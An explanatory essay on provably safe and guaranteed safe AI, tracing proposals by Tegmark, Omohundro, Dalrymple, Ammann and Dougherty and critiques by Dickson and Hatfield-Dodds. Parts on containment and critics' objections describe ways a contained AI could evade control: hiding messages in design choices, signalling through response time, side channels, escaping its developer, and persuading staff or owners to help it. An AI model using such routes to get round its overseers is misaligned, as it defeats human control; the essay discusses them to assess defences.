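# Narrow guaranteed systems as an answer to critics of provably safe AI

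## What provable safety promised and why critics doubted it

Provably safe AI is an approach in which a powerful AI system may take an action only if a mathematical proof shows that the action is safe. Its method comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that took shape in the 1980s and was in routine use by chip designers by 2000. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an ambitious version of the approach in 2023. In 2024, a larger group that included Omohundro, with David Dalrymple as first author, generalised it under the name guaranteed safe AI. Much of the argument since then has been about how much of the world such proofs can cover.

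### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. The precise statement of that property is the specification. A program a few lines long is enough to show how the two fit together. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a routine that computes the absolute value of a whole number. A variant of it looks like this:

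```
method Magnitude(n: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= 0
{
  if n < 0 { m := -n; } else { m := n; }
}
```

The "ensures" line is the specification, which requires the output to be zero or more for any input. The code between the braces is the implementation. Before the program runs, Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the "ensures" line. The proof has two cases. If n is negative, the routine returns −n, which is positive. If n is not negative, the routine returns n, which is already zero or more. These cases cover every whole number, so the property holds for all of them without any testing. If the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the proof for negative inputs would fail and Dafny would reject the program. This kind of mismatch between what a system does and what its specification requires is the implementation gap, which a proof can close.

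A proof cannot close the world gap, which is the difference between the real world and the proof's specification and model. Even this routine has one. Its specification may be weaker than its author intended. For example, Dafny would accept a routine that returns 7 for every input, because 7 satisfies "zero or more". Dafny's integers also have no upper limit, unlike those in most running software. In Java, the same logic with ordinary 32-bit integers returns a negative number for the input −2,147,483,648, because the format cannot represent the matching positive number. A verifier with a model of 32-bit arithmetic would catch that, so better modelling shrinks the world gap, but something always stays outside the model. A lift controller might run the routine on the measured distance between the cabin and the nearest floor, and open the doors when the result is close to zero. If the distance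 sensor sticks at zero, the doors open onto the shaft even though the code is correct and the proof is valid.

The Java example also explains why proofs appeal to people who worry about intelligent opponents. Exactly one of roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs breaks the routine. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of finding it, while an attacker who has read the code needs only one attempt.

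### The 2023 proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro started from that asymmetry. AI companies steer their models largely by training them on human feedback, which makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out, and anyone can download an openly released model and alter it. They argued that making bad behaviour rare offers little protection against an opponent more capable than any human hacker, but making it mathematically impossible does protect, because greater intelligence does not help anyone do what is provably impossible.

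Their plan begins with AI systems discovering useful algorithms and knowledge. These systems or others then rewrite what was learned as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. A worldwide standard would require powerful chips and operating systems to run only proof-carrying code. Humans would keep control of the specifications and leave the programming and proving to machines.

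Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the same rule for physical devices. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They gave the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and sends drones to spread it. Their scheme would block the attack at every step for lack of a proof. The design software would produce only what it could prove safe for humans, the processors would run only certified AI, and without the required proofs the DNA synthesis machine would not start and the drones would not take off.

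They called this plan "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof within that theory. Computers have finitely many states, so if there is no proof that a computer system has some safety property, there must be some way to violate that property. A sufficiently capable AGI may find it, and a malicious one will use it.

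The argument is valid for a finite model, but it doesn't fully support the claim. A proof that exists in principle may be too long for any computer to store, so failing to find one does not show that a flaw exists. The theorem also applies only to the system as modelled, and a model can leave out things that matter, as the lift doors example shows. Tegmark and Omohundro granted that an infrastructure might be safe without anybody having the proof, but objected that people would then be making decisions without a guarantee, on evidence that an adversary could forge. This is a fair defence of the word "guarantees", but it gives weaker support to the same paper's claim that the approach is "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk", since a risk can be avoided without a guarantee.

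The paper also describes easier problems, with clear specifications, to work on before trying to formalise a rule against driving humanity extinct. These include keeping intruders without valid credentials out of a computer, protecting private messages, and securing critical infrastructure. The paper presents them as worth solving for their own sake and as practice for the harder problems.

They also expected AI to take over the work of writing proofs soon, and it has made good progress. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which he and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. In a second talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported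 success rates for AI systems that write code together with its proof: 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Finding proofs has become less contentious than deciding what to prove and which model of the world to prove it about.

### A checker around the AI

Neither proposal depends on proving a large language model safe from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, though a newcomer might expect "provably safe AI" to mean that. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of such models were far too messy for such a proof, and they expected that the powerful programs people eventually deploy would mostly not be neural networks.

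In a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro wrote that researchers can verify some properties of simpler networks by computing geometric regions that are certain to contain every possible output. He agreed with critics that this is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Even with faster verifiers, a proof about the weights alone would not establish whether an output does harm, because that depends on what happens after the output leaves the network, for example in a drone or a power station.

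The alternative is a gatekeeper, a checker between an AI and the world that lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. The AI, which can be inscrutable, receives a problem and a specification and must return a solution with a proof that it meets the specification. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a roughly 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People have to trust those few hundred lines and the specification, but they do not have to trust the AI or understand the proof.

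A gatekeeper that allows only actions proven safe will block every action that is unsafe according to its model, but it will also block safe actions that lack a proof. If nobody can supply the proofs, the system is perfectly safe but useless. How often that would happen depends heavily on the task.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), used "gatekeeper" more broadly, to mean a whole workflow in which AI systems help to build the model of the world, search for proofs, and train a controller for one particular job. That controller may be a neural network, adapted from a larger model to make it easy to verify. Since Dalrymple planned to prove properties of these purpose-built networks, the case against verifying weights concerns large general models.

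### The 2024 framework

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a family of designs that share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

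Dafny could verify the absolute-value routine without a world model because the specification covered only the routine's own output. Some useful properties of an AI can also be proved without one. Dalrymple's example is adversarial robustness, which means roughly that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer. But he pointed out that every kind of physical safety requires a world model. To prove that a controller will not cause a blackout, someone must first write down how the grid responds to the controller's commands. The guarantee depends entirely on this description, which is why Dalrymple wanted teams of human experts to audit it.

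The description can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that includes everything that can really happen and may include more. A grid model that lets any wind farm drop to zero output at any moment is too pessimistic, but a controller that maintains supply in that model will also maintain it in milder conditions. If the model allows too many failures at once, however, no controller can meet the specification, so none can be proved safe.

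The framework adds a runtime monitor as a second line of defence. The monitor compares the running system with the model's predictions and reacts when they diverge, for instance by handing control to a simpler backup.

Guarantees in this framework come in different strengths. The paper ranks verifiers on a numbered scale, and the main steps, simplified, are these:

| Evidence | What someone does | What it establishes |
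|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tries a finite set of inputs, or has skilled users hunt for failures | A failure rate on those inputs, or the fact that nobody found a failure |
| Converging estimate | Computes the probability of harm in the world model by a method that approaches the true value with more work | A figure that may still be off by an unknown amount |
| Sound bound | Proves an upper limit on the probability of harm in the world model | Harm is at most this likely, if the model is sound |
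| Proof of impossibility | Proves that the world model contains no path to harm | Harm cannot happen, if the model is sound |

Dalrymple aimed his own programme at levels seven to nine of the scale, which include both converging estimates and sound bounds. He preferred a guarantee that Pr(harm | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in an infinite family of plausible ones. A test samples only some of these conditions, so an adversary can look for the ones it missed.

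Choosing p also requires care because small risks add up. Suppose a verifier certifies a controller for one day at a time, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm each day. Over ten years of daily renewals, the limit on the total chance of harm rises to about 3,650 in a million, or roughly 0.4%. That limit may be excellent for a controller in a warehouse but unacceptable for one in charge of a nuclear arsenal.

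By 2024, "provable safety" referred to two different promises. Tegmark, in his 2023 talk, wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics. Under the later framework, a proven limit on the probability of harm would be enough. Criticism of the first promise may not apply to the second, though both promises depend on the world model.

### The doubt, and the domains that might escape it

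Critics doubted that anyone could write such a model for the places where a general-purpose AI would work. This kind of AI takes on open-ended tasks, often through ordinary language, without a fixed list of permitted situations. Whether a paragraph of text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody has equations for that. Biology poses a similar problem because the effect of a new virus depends on bodies that science only partly understands. A proof does not cover anything the model omits, and a model that included everything would be too large to build, let alone verify. Dickson made a version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), as did Hatfield-Dodds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepted in her 2025 reply that the method does not work for chatbots, but said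 it should work for electrical grids and supply chains.

Her answer relies on bounded domains, settings whose relevant behaviour, inputs and dangers can be written down in a model of manageable size. The absolute-value routine is one example. A lock that opens only for the correct key is another, provided that the dangers considered are wrong keys and not forced entry. Whether a domain is bounded therefore depends partly on the property somebody wants to prove about it.

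Many of the advocates' examples are also cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to a physical process, as in a power grid or an aircraft. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 rewrite of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann explained that these systems are hard to model because they combine step-by-step software with continuously varying physical quantities, and predictable computation with partly random surroundings. Existing modelling languages tend to suit only some of these features.

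The dispute is easier to follow if "cyber-physical" and "bounded" are treated as separate ideas. A sorting program is bounded and controls nothing physical. A driverless car on a city street is cyber-physical, but pedestrians, cyclists and police officers waving traffic through a red light make it very hard to bound. A power grid falls in between, because engineers have good equations for current and voltage but much poorer ones for the people who use the electricity or might attack the network.

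## The case for starting with bounded domains

Most advocates of guaranteed safe AI would start with systems that engineers can already model well, such as a chip, a lock or a power grid. They disagree about where that leads. Nora Ammann expects many separate applications to add up to wide coverage. Steve Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, regard the early projects as foundations for an infrastructure that no AI can subvert. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, thinks proofs can make attacks harder but will always leave attackers other ways in.

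### Where a model can be good enough

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argued that the approach deserves serious investment and that its critics had not shown otherwise. She did not argue that it will succeed, or that it would deal with every risk from AI. She had in mind domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they make forecasts unreliable, as happens with the weather after a couple of weeks. Engineers can still write a sound model of such a system, but it soon has to allow so many outcomes that nobody can prove much from it.

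She also excluded problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their choices average out. Suppose that each of a million households has a 1% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. We can't predict whether a particular household is boiling water, but the total will almost always be within about 300 of 10,000. The estimate fails if the households stop acting independently, perhaps because a televised football match has reached half-time or somebody has hacked the kettles. A domain can therefore be bounded in ordinary operation but not when someone attacks it.

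Dickson had objected that a guarantee about the physical world would need detailed data on the world's starting state. Ammann replied that only exact predictions need such data, and that a sound overapproximation does not have to predict exactly. She also pointed to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people. Ammann acknowledged that nobody has proved a limit on the error the springs introduce, so the robot is evidence that crude models can be useful but not that they can be sound.

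Ammann's boldest example comes from biology. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's virulence would take a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a whole human body. Ammann thought a safety check could instead determine whether the virus can get into a human cell at all, which is easier. Her method would pair every protein encoded by the virus's genes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair can interact in a way that lets the virus in. The simulation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepted that it is beyond current technology.

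A conservative question like this can bound a domain that seems impossible to bound, but the model can still leave something out. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so a model containing only proteins could wrongly classify them as safe. A DNA sequence can also be dangerous without infecting anyone, for example if it codes for a toxin or for a virus that kills crops.

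Ammann suggested the black-box simplex architecture for AI controllers that are too complicated to verify. A simple backup controller stands by while the advanced one runs, and the proof has to show only that the backup can still keep the system safe. For example, suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. The backup shuts the inlet valve, which takes a minute to close and lets in at most another metre of water, so the backup can prevent an overflow from any level up to 9 metres. Each minute, a checker calculates the highest level that the AI's next command could produce. The command goes through if that level is 9 metres or less. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the water is still at or below 9 metres.

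The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI chooses its commands or predict what it will do next week. A short guarantee is enough if the checker keeps renewing it, which also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods. The proof still depends on a model of how fast water can flow in and whether the valve will close, but that model is much smaller than a full account of the AI and the tank.

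### Which AI systems the guarantees are for

Ammann aimed these methods at a range of AI capability that starts above the level at which AI significantly helps malicious people cause large-scale harm. Systems in this range might manipulate the people who talk to them, copy themselves onto other computers, or do research that improves their own abilities. The range ends below an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit matters because a proof offers no protection against an effect that nobody knew to include in the model.

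Ammann proposes to contain such an AI and extract useful work from it without changing its goals. The containment can be very tight. An AI choosing among many correct designs could hide a message or a harmful feature in its choice, so she would ask it for a solution and a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

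Most engineering problems have many acceptable answers, so she would sometimes relax the rule and instead cap the information an answer can convey. A choice among 1,024 equally acceptable designs conveys ten bits. A commenter pointed out that the AI might also signal through its response time, which a specification of its answers would not cover. Even if the containment worked, the system would be very unlike a conversational assistant.

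### How narrow applications could add up

A verified grid controller protects only one grid, but Ammann argued that the method of making it is general. Once a team has used AI tools to model a grid and verify its controller, it can use the same tools on a water network or a supply chain. With enough of these applications, she argued, the approach could cover many domains even though no single system was general.

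The argument depends on how much each new domain costs to add. If the shared tools cost F and each domain costs a further c, then n domains cost F + nc. Sharing the tools across many domains makes the total affordable only if c is small, and c includes the expert work of modelling the domain and deciding what counts as safe. AI can speed this up, but Ammann did not want to automate the modelling completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model that the proofs rely on. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), she wrote that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", especially at scale.

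Ammann now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has changed its plans since 2024 and is largely an attempt to reduce c. In her 2026 rewrite of Dalrymple's programme thesis, she proposed a common mathematical language in which specialists from different fields could express and combine their models. She compared this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. The programme would start with cybersecurity, then move on to hardware and physical systems. She expected others to build the most consequential applications after the programme ends in 2027.

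Her candidate domains range from compilers and medical devices to vaccine supply chains. They also include weather, climate and epidemics, which look like the chaotic or human-driven subjects she had ruled out a year earlier. The list is this broad partly because she promised less for scientific models of this kind. She did not propose certified automatic control for them, only a way to make them easier to audit, and the check may have to be for consistency rather than correctness.

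Separate guarantees also have to fit together. Suppose one team proves that a grid stays stable as long as its control messages arrive within a second, and another proves that the telephone network delivers messages within a second as long as it has power. Both proofs are valid, but neither rules out the grid and the network causing each other to fail. The ARIA programme aims to produce a library of results about combining models and guarantees. A further question is whether a large collection of guaranteed tools could replace a general-purpose agent.

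Ammann thought even partial coverage would be worth having, especially in critical infrastructure. A proof that a class of bugs is absent helps only defenders, whereas an AI that finds bugs is equally useful to attackers. Proofs could also help rivals reach agreements. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, each could give the other a checkable proof that its data centres had stayed under the limit. Neither would have to trust the other's word, and suitable cryptography would let both keep what they were training secret. It is less clear how much all this would lower the total risk from AI.

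### Infrastructure that no AI can subvert

Omohundro and Goldhaber set out their version in an August 2024 essay, *Provably Safe AI*. They started from short timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that human-level AI was likely by 2027, and they thought even a 10% chance of AI transforming society by 2030 meant preparation had to begin immediately. They did not expect a pause in AI development to hold, because other countries could continue, and they expected powerful models to spread through open release. They concluded that if dangerous AI will exist and some people will misuse it, the remaining option is to make its targets impossible to break.

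Omohundro and Goldhaber listed 14 projects. Some are tools, such as translators between the languages of different proof systems, or a reusable library of safety specifications. Others are demonstrations, including an unpickable mechanical lock, a secure camera system and a small network with verified hardware and software. These projects are tiny compared with the problem of AI safety, but Omohundro and Goldhaber expected AI to make the later work much faster. A safe industrial control system that took a software team a year to build in 2024 might take an AI tool an afternoon two years later, if somebody had already written the specification. They also expected politicians to act only after a disaster, and wanted plans and working examples ready by then.

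In the comments, one reader objected that proving that a voting scheme was implemented correctly was far less ambitious than making society safe from superhuman AI, and no substitute for a pause. Omohundro replied that any lack of ambition was "just for this initial stage". The later stages need the earlier ones, since nobody can rely on a contract enforced by software if an attacker can tamper with the hardware it runs on. He described a possible end state in which verified infrastructure puts absolute limits on the world's computing power, on AIs' freedom to act, and on their ability to improve themselves.

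He wants to go that far because he still believes, as in his 2023 paper with Tegmark, that attackers will exploit whatever remains unproved. Recent experience supports this view. In an early edition of *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), Dougherty noted that the security company AISLE had found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that experts had examined for years.

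But this claim is hard to reconcile with a strategy of starting small. If attackers exploit everything unproved, securing the power grid may just send them to the water supply, and we won't be safe until coverage is almost complete. Omohundro and Goldhaber said that each extension of the "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover harder. That is reasonable if attackers have limited time, or if defenders secure the systems that attackers need most. Still, Omohundro's end state requires near-total coverage, unlike Ammann's.

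Progress has also been slower than they hoped. In their optimistic scenario, which they did not present as a forecast, groups would adapt an open model in 2025 to write verified replacements for existing code, and the world's software vulnerabilities would then "rapidly disappear". In early 2026 Dougherty judged that attackers still had the advantage.

### Proof as one layer among several

In October 2025, Dougherty accepted that a proof can close the implementation gap for a piece of software. But an attacker can still exploit the world gap, often through a side channel, where information leaks through physical behaviour the specification ignores, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it draws. He therefore treats proof as one layer in the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer of defence has holes and the aim is to stack the layers so that the holes do not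 line up.

An extra layer of defense is useful to the extent that it stops attacks the other layers miss. If two independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% get through both, but if they have identical weaknesses, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Verified software does well by this standard, because the tricks that persuade a chatbot to ignore its training have no effect on a proof checker. An intelligent attacker will still look for attacks that get past every layer, so the share that succeeds may be much higher than 1%.

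Dougherty regards attempts to prove the AI itself correct as a dead end. He pointed to a 2024 experiment in which Jason Gross and colleagues proved facts about very small transformers doing a toy task. The work required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. Ammann and Omohundro also gave up on verifying large models, but Dougherty further thinks that a capable AI would exploit the flaws in any formal specification of human values, and probably of mechanical engineering too. He is most comfortable with pure functions, programs like the absolute-value routine that turn an input into an output and do nothing else.

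Dougherty wants to use proofs to make infrastructure sturdier. He recalled a researcher in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, whose plans relied heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers. The researcher asked him to make sure that SSH was not broken. Hardening could also slow an AI that had escaped from its developer, because it would need computers, money and access, and would lose time on every system it failed to break into. Dougherty suggested that this threat could justify spending more on protecting a power grid than would be worthwhile against human attackers.

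He does not think that hardening would stop an arbitrarily capable AI, which could probably still escape a verified box through a side channel. He is betting that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs well before it becomes that dangerous, and that defenders can use the time in between.

In late 2025 he changed his newsletter's name from *Progress in GSAI*, short for guaranteed safe AI, to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). He explained that the word "guarantee" did not suggest Swiss cheese, meaning layers of imperfect defences, and that he saw more value in uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. He also called for somebody to fund an organisation to study how to find out what people want from a program and check that the specification matches. His collaborator Max von Hippel wrote in *Proofs, Not Prayers* (2026) that formal methods will not stop a model from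 teaching someone how to make a chemical weapon. The two also warned in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) that formal code can itself be sloppy.

### Whether the world gap can be closed

Omohundro wants to close the world gap by rewriting each engineering discipline as formal models grounded in fundamental physics. For the most sensitive infrastructure, he would require proofs that hold against any attacker that obeys the laws of physics. Otherwise an adversary can attack through physical details that the model leaves out. For example, mechanical engineers have reliable equations for steel beams, but those equations may not hold if someone has tampered with the steel.

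Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) partly supported this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They saw good reason to think that current physics is completely accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, but added in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. People have to learn those facts through observations, which can be incomplete.

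Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can choose designs whose safety proofs depend on fewer facts. He would have a biosafety board list the sequences a DNA synthesis machine may make, and the machine would make nothing else. It would not need to work out which sequences are harmful, whereas Ammann's biological check would. This takes biology out of the proof, but it does not close the world gap. The board may approve a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, and an attacker may still find a way to tamper with the machine.

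Ammann does not expect a model to match the world, but she thinks a cautious one can allow for everything relevant, with a runtime monitor to catch what it misses. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if anyone had a real guarantee. That seems too hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks this while the system runs. He also doubted that anyone can build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. This objection is stronger, because no proof can show that a list of physical possibilities is complete.

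In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty described guaranteed safe AI as a source of Swiss cheese layers. Ammann replied that she did not think of it that way, and Dougherty answered that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. Much of that exchange is about words, because Ammann also wants to combine proofs with other safety methods. Dougherty's disagreement with Omohundro is more substantial. According to Dougherty, Omohundro told him in an email that he would rather try to close the world gap than fully embrace defence in depth.

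Dougherty promises the least, but that position is the easiest to defend because it requires only that some proofs block some attacks. Ammann's position requires cautious models to work across whole industries, and Omohundro's requires them to work almost everywhere.

### Why Ammann does not regard this as a retreat

Ammann presents the focus on grids and supply chains as a clearer statement of the original plan, though readers who remember the 2023 promise of "safe controlled AGI" may see it as a retreat. In her account, a safety specification defines which states are acceptable in a particular context of use, and the approach never included a promise of 100% safety or of a way to align an AI's goals with human values.

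The 2024 paper supports her on the design. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that the world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. Their example of a specification that is very hard to write was that a chatbot must never offer harmful advice. They also expected useful partial successes even if the most ambitious proposals failed. Dalrymple described his programme similarly on ARIA's website, where he wrote of using general-purpose AI to construct "guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems".

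The paper gives Ammann less support on the question of ambition. It defines the AI safety problem to include systems more intelligent than people, and proposes strategies "for solving this problem in general". Its examples include a household robot that ensures no harm comes to humans, a medical adviser, and a "climate agent" that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. Each has a context of use, which is consistent with what Ammann says, but a context of use is not necessarily a bounded domain. The household robot would work in a family home, for example, and nobody has written a model of everything that can happen in one.

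## The case that this is a concession

Critics see the narrow focus as evidence that advocates have made a concession without admitting it. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but talk about what current and near-future AI needs when arguing that guarantees are important. Much of the AI that worries people is general-purpose and takes instructions in natural language, so the feasibility argument doesn't cover the systems that make the case for importance persuasive. He saw a similar inconsistency in how advocates describe existing safety practice, which they sometimes offer to complement and sometimes dismiss as irresponsible.

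Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in the mix of safety research. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool with roughly a million users that tests Python programs on randomised inputs. He attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper but turned down an offer to co-author it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he said he was broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software, but that it was no substitute for working on AI safety. He later wrote more bluntly that better software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". He then added that of course it could be part of one, and referred readers back to his complaint about feasibility and importance. He objects to security work mainly when people use it to support a much larger claim.

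### Dickson's argument from hard-to-model threats

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the most serious AI threats all eventually involve a system acting on complicated surroundings that include people, and that nobody can model such surroundings precisely. If he is right, more dangerous problems are also harder to solve, and the feasible cases are likely to remain separate from the important ones. Success with chips and grids would then be poor evidence that harder problems can be solved, because engineers would have picked chips and grids for being easy.

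Dickson illustrated the difficulty with a new virus. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about two billion atoms. They used a minimal cell because a human one would have been too hard. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thought a precise prediction of harm would require simulating all of them for years. He thought misinformation would be even harder to rule out. The model's developer would not know who would read a message and could not easily define misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

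Dickson called these threats straightforward compared with loss of control, in which an AI escapes human direction. He concluded that if we can't expect guarantees about DNA machines, drones or chatbots, we should be even more sceptical of guarantees about loss of control.

The best reply is that a proof can model a barrier that the harm has to get past, rather than the harm itself. Omohundro's DNA machine, which makes only sequences on an approved list, needs no simulation of a human body. It has to compare two strings of letters and resist tampering, which is hard, but is an engineering problem rather than a biological one. Dickson largely treats the barrier as if it were as hard to model as the danger it blocks.

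But the list moves some of the difficulty to human reviewers. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asked advocates to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on gene editing and on preventing engineered pandemics. A researcher like Esvelt may need sequences that aren't on any list because nobody has made them before. A biosafety board would have to judge each one, and it would face the question Dickson thought no model could answer.

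A barrier also covers only the routes that pass through it. Suppose a data centre has a door that provably opens only for authorised staff. An AI could still get the door opened without defeating the lock by persuading a member of staff to open it, and a proof about the lock doesn't show how easily staff can be persuaded.

People were arguing about this well before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, an essay from 2012, opens with a claim by Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, that the only useful questions about advanced AI were about computer security. He argued that if we could protect computers from malicious software as well as we can protect encrypted messages, it would not matter how clever the software was or what goals it had. Eleven years later, Tegmark and Omohundro built their case on much the same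 idea.

The essay's author, the programmer behind the Crypto++ encryption library, had once agreed with Szabo and had started the library partly for that reason. He gave up the view for two reasons. First, the economics of security seemed to favor attackers in every field except cryptography, and even dedicated security programs such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had shipped with holes. Second, he thought that security, defined broadly enough, becomes a question about goals. He imagined living in an impregnable fortress and still losing, because an AI talks him out of his own goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. His robot servant could likewise start serving the AI while believing it still served him. Telling whether a person or a machine has been subverted requires knowing what its goals were supposed to be, a subject Szabo had hoped to avoid.

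Cheap machine-written proofs weaken the economic objection, because they could give ordinary software some of the advantage defenders already have in cryptography. But they don't stop an AI from persuading people to help it. A narrower version of Dickson's conclusion therefore seems right: success in bounded domains is decent evidence about threats that must break into a machine, but almost no evidence about threats that work by persuasion. Much of Dickson's case still stands, since an AI could escape control by either means.

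### Whether it offers an alternative to a pause

In August 2024 the same programmer raised his doubts with Omohundro in the comments under *Provably Safe AI*. He asked whether Omohundro expected to formalise whole social systems, given how little anyone understands about human values. Omohundro answered that the deeper philosophical questions could wait. He suggested that a good path might start with precise versions of mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting (in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last), so that people could be confident their infrastructure implemented them.

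Because the essay talked of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029, the programmer had assumed the proofs would have to withstand it. He welcomed the less ambitious goal as more feasible, but a correctly implemented voting system does not stop an AI-designed bioweapon, and he could no longer see how the agenda offered an alternative to pausing AI. He also doubted the schedule, because cryptographers had needed decades to define properties that seemed much simpler.

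Besides replying that the modest goals were only for the initial stage, Omohundro said that a pause would be great if it were possible, and that he had signed the open letter calling for one. He expected a pause to bring a short delay at best, and thought humanity should use that time to work out the pieces of provable safety. On this account, his programme is work to do during a pause rather than instead of one. Another commenter added that even a temporary pause would help by giving people more time.

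The essay's objection to a pause, that not everyone would comply, also applies to its own long-term plan. Chips that run only provably constrained models protect the world only if manufacturers everywhere adopt them and nobody keeps enough of the old ones. Checkable proofs would help a treaty's signatories trust one another, but they would not constrain a country that refuses to sign. The programmer was right that the early projects cannot replace a pause, and the later ones would need almost as much international agreement as a pause.

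### Whether advocates contradict one another

Hatfield-Dodds's charge contains three claims that need separate evidence: that different advocates contradict one another, that the same advocates have changed what they claim, and that what remains is too small to matter.

Advocates contradict one another, most plainly on DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds had said that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In response, Ammann defended a conservative version of that check, but Omohundro commented under her post that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. Dougherty wrote in the same thread that he could mostly agree with Hatfield-Dodds's talk and still work on guaranteed safe AI.

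Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that the arguments he found inconsistent often came from different people. Such disagreement is normal in a young field and doesn't refute any one advocate. But a funder who combines Omohundro's claims about the stakes with Ammann's claims about feasibility can be misled into paying for something that neither of them defends.

It would be more damaging if one person made both arguments, and Ammann comes close. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she summarised the 2024 paper as holding that developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees for systems above some threshold of risk or capability. She compared this with the standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants, but further on wrote that specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable. Together, these statements imply that a company whose chatbot crosses the threshold cannot meet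 the requirement and so cannot release it. That position is consistent, but it amounts to a ban on the most widely used kind of advanced AI, though she did not say so.

A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, pressed Ammann on this. Her target range includes AI that can model and exploit human psychology. The commenter strongly expected the approach not to handle such systems unless it amounted to not building them, or to using them only for tasks with formally verifiable answers. The commenter wanted Ammann to say so more directly if it meant not building them, and to estimate how much economically valuable work the verifiable tasks cover if it meant restricting them to those. The commenter also asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

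Another reader suggested a rule based on Ammann's idea of capping the information in an AI's answers. The reader would assume that no message shorter than N bits can subvert a person, and never let the AI send more than that. The rule has the right form, because it needs no theory of how persuasion works. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and the reader pointed out that it would depend on timing, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may do more harm than the same number spread over a year. Drugs, disease and other physical influences on the mind would need separate proofs. The approach would probably forbid anything resembling a conversation.

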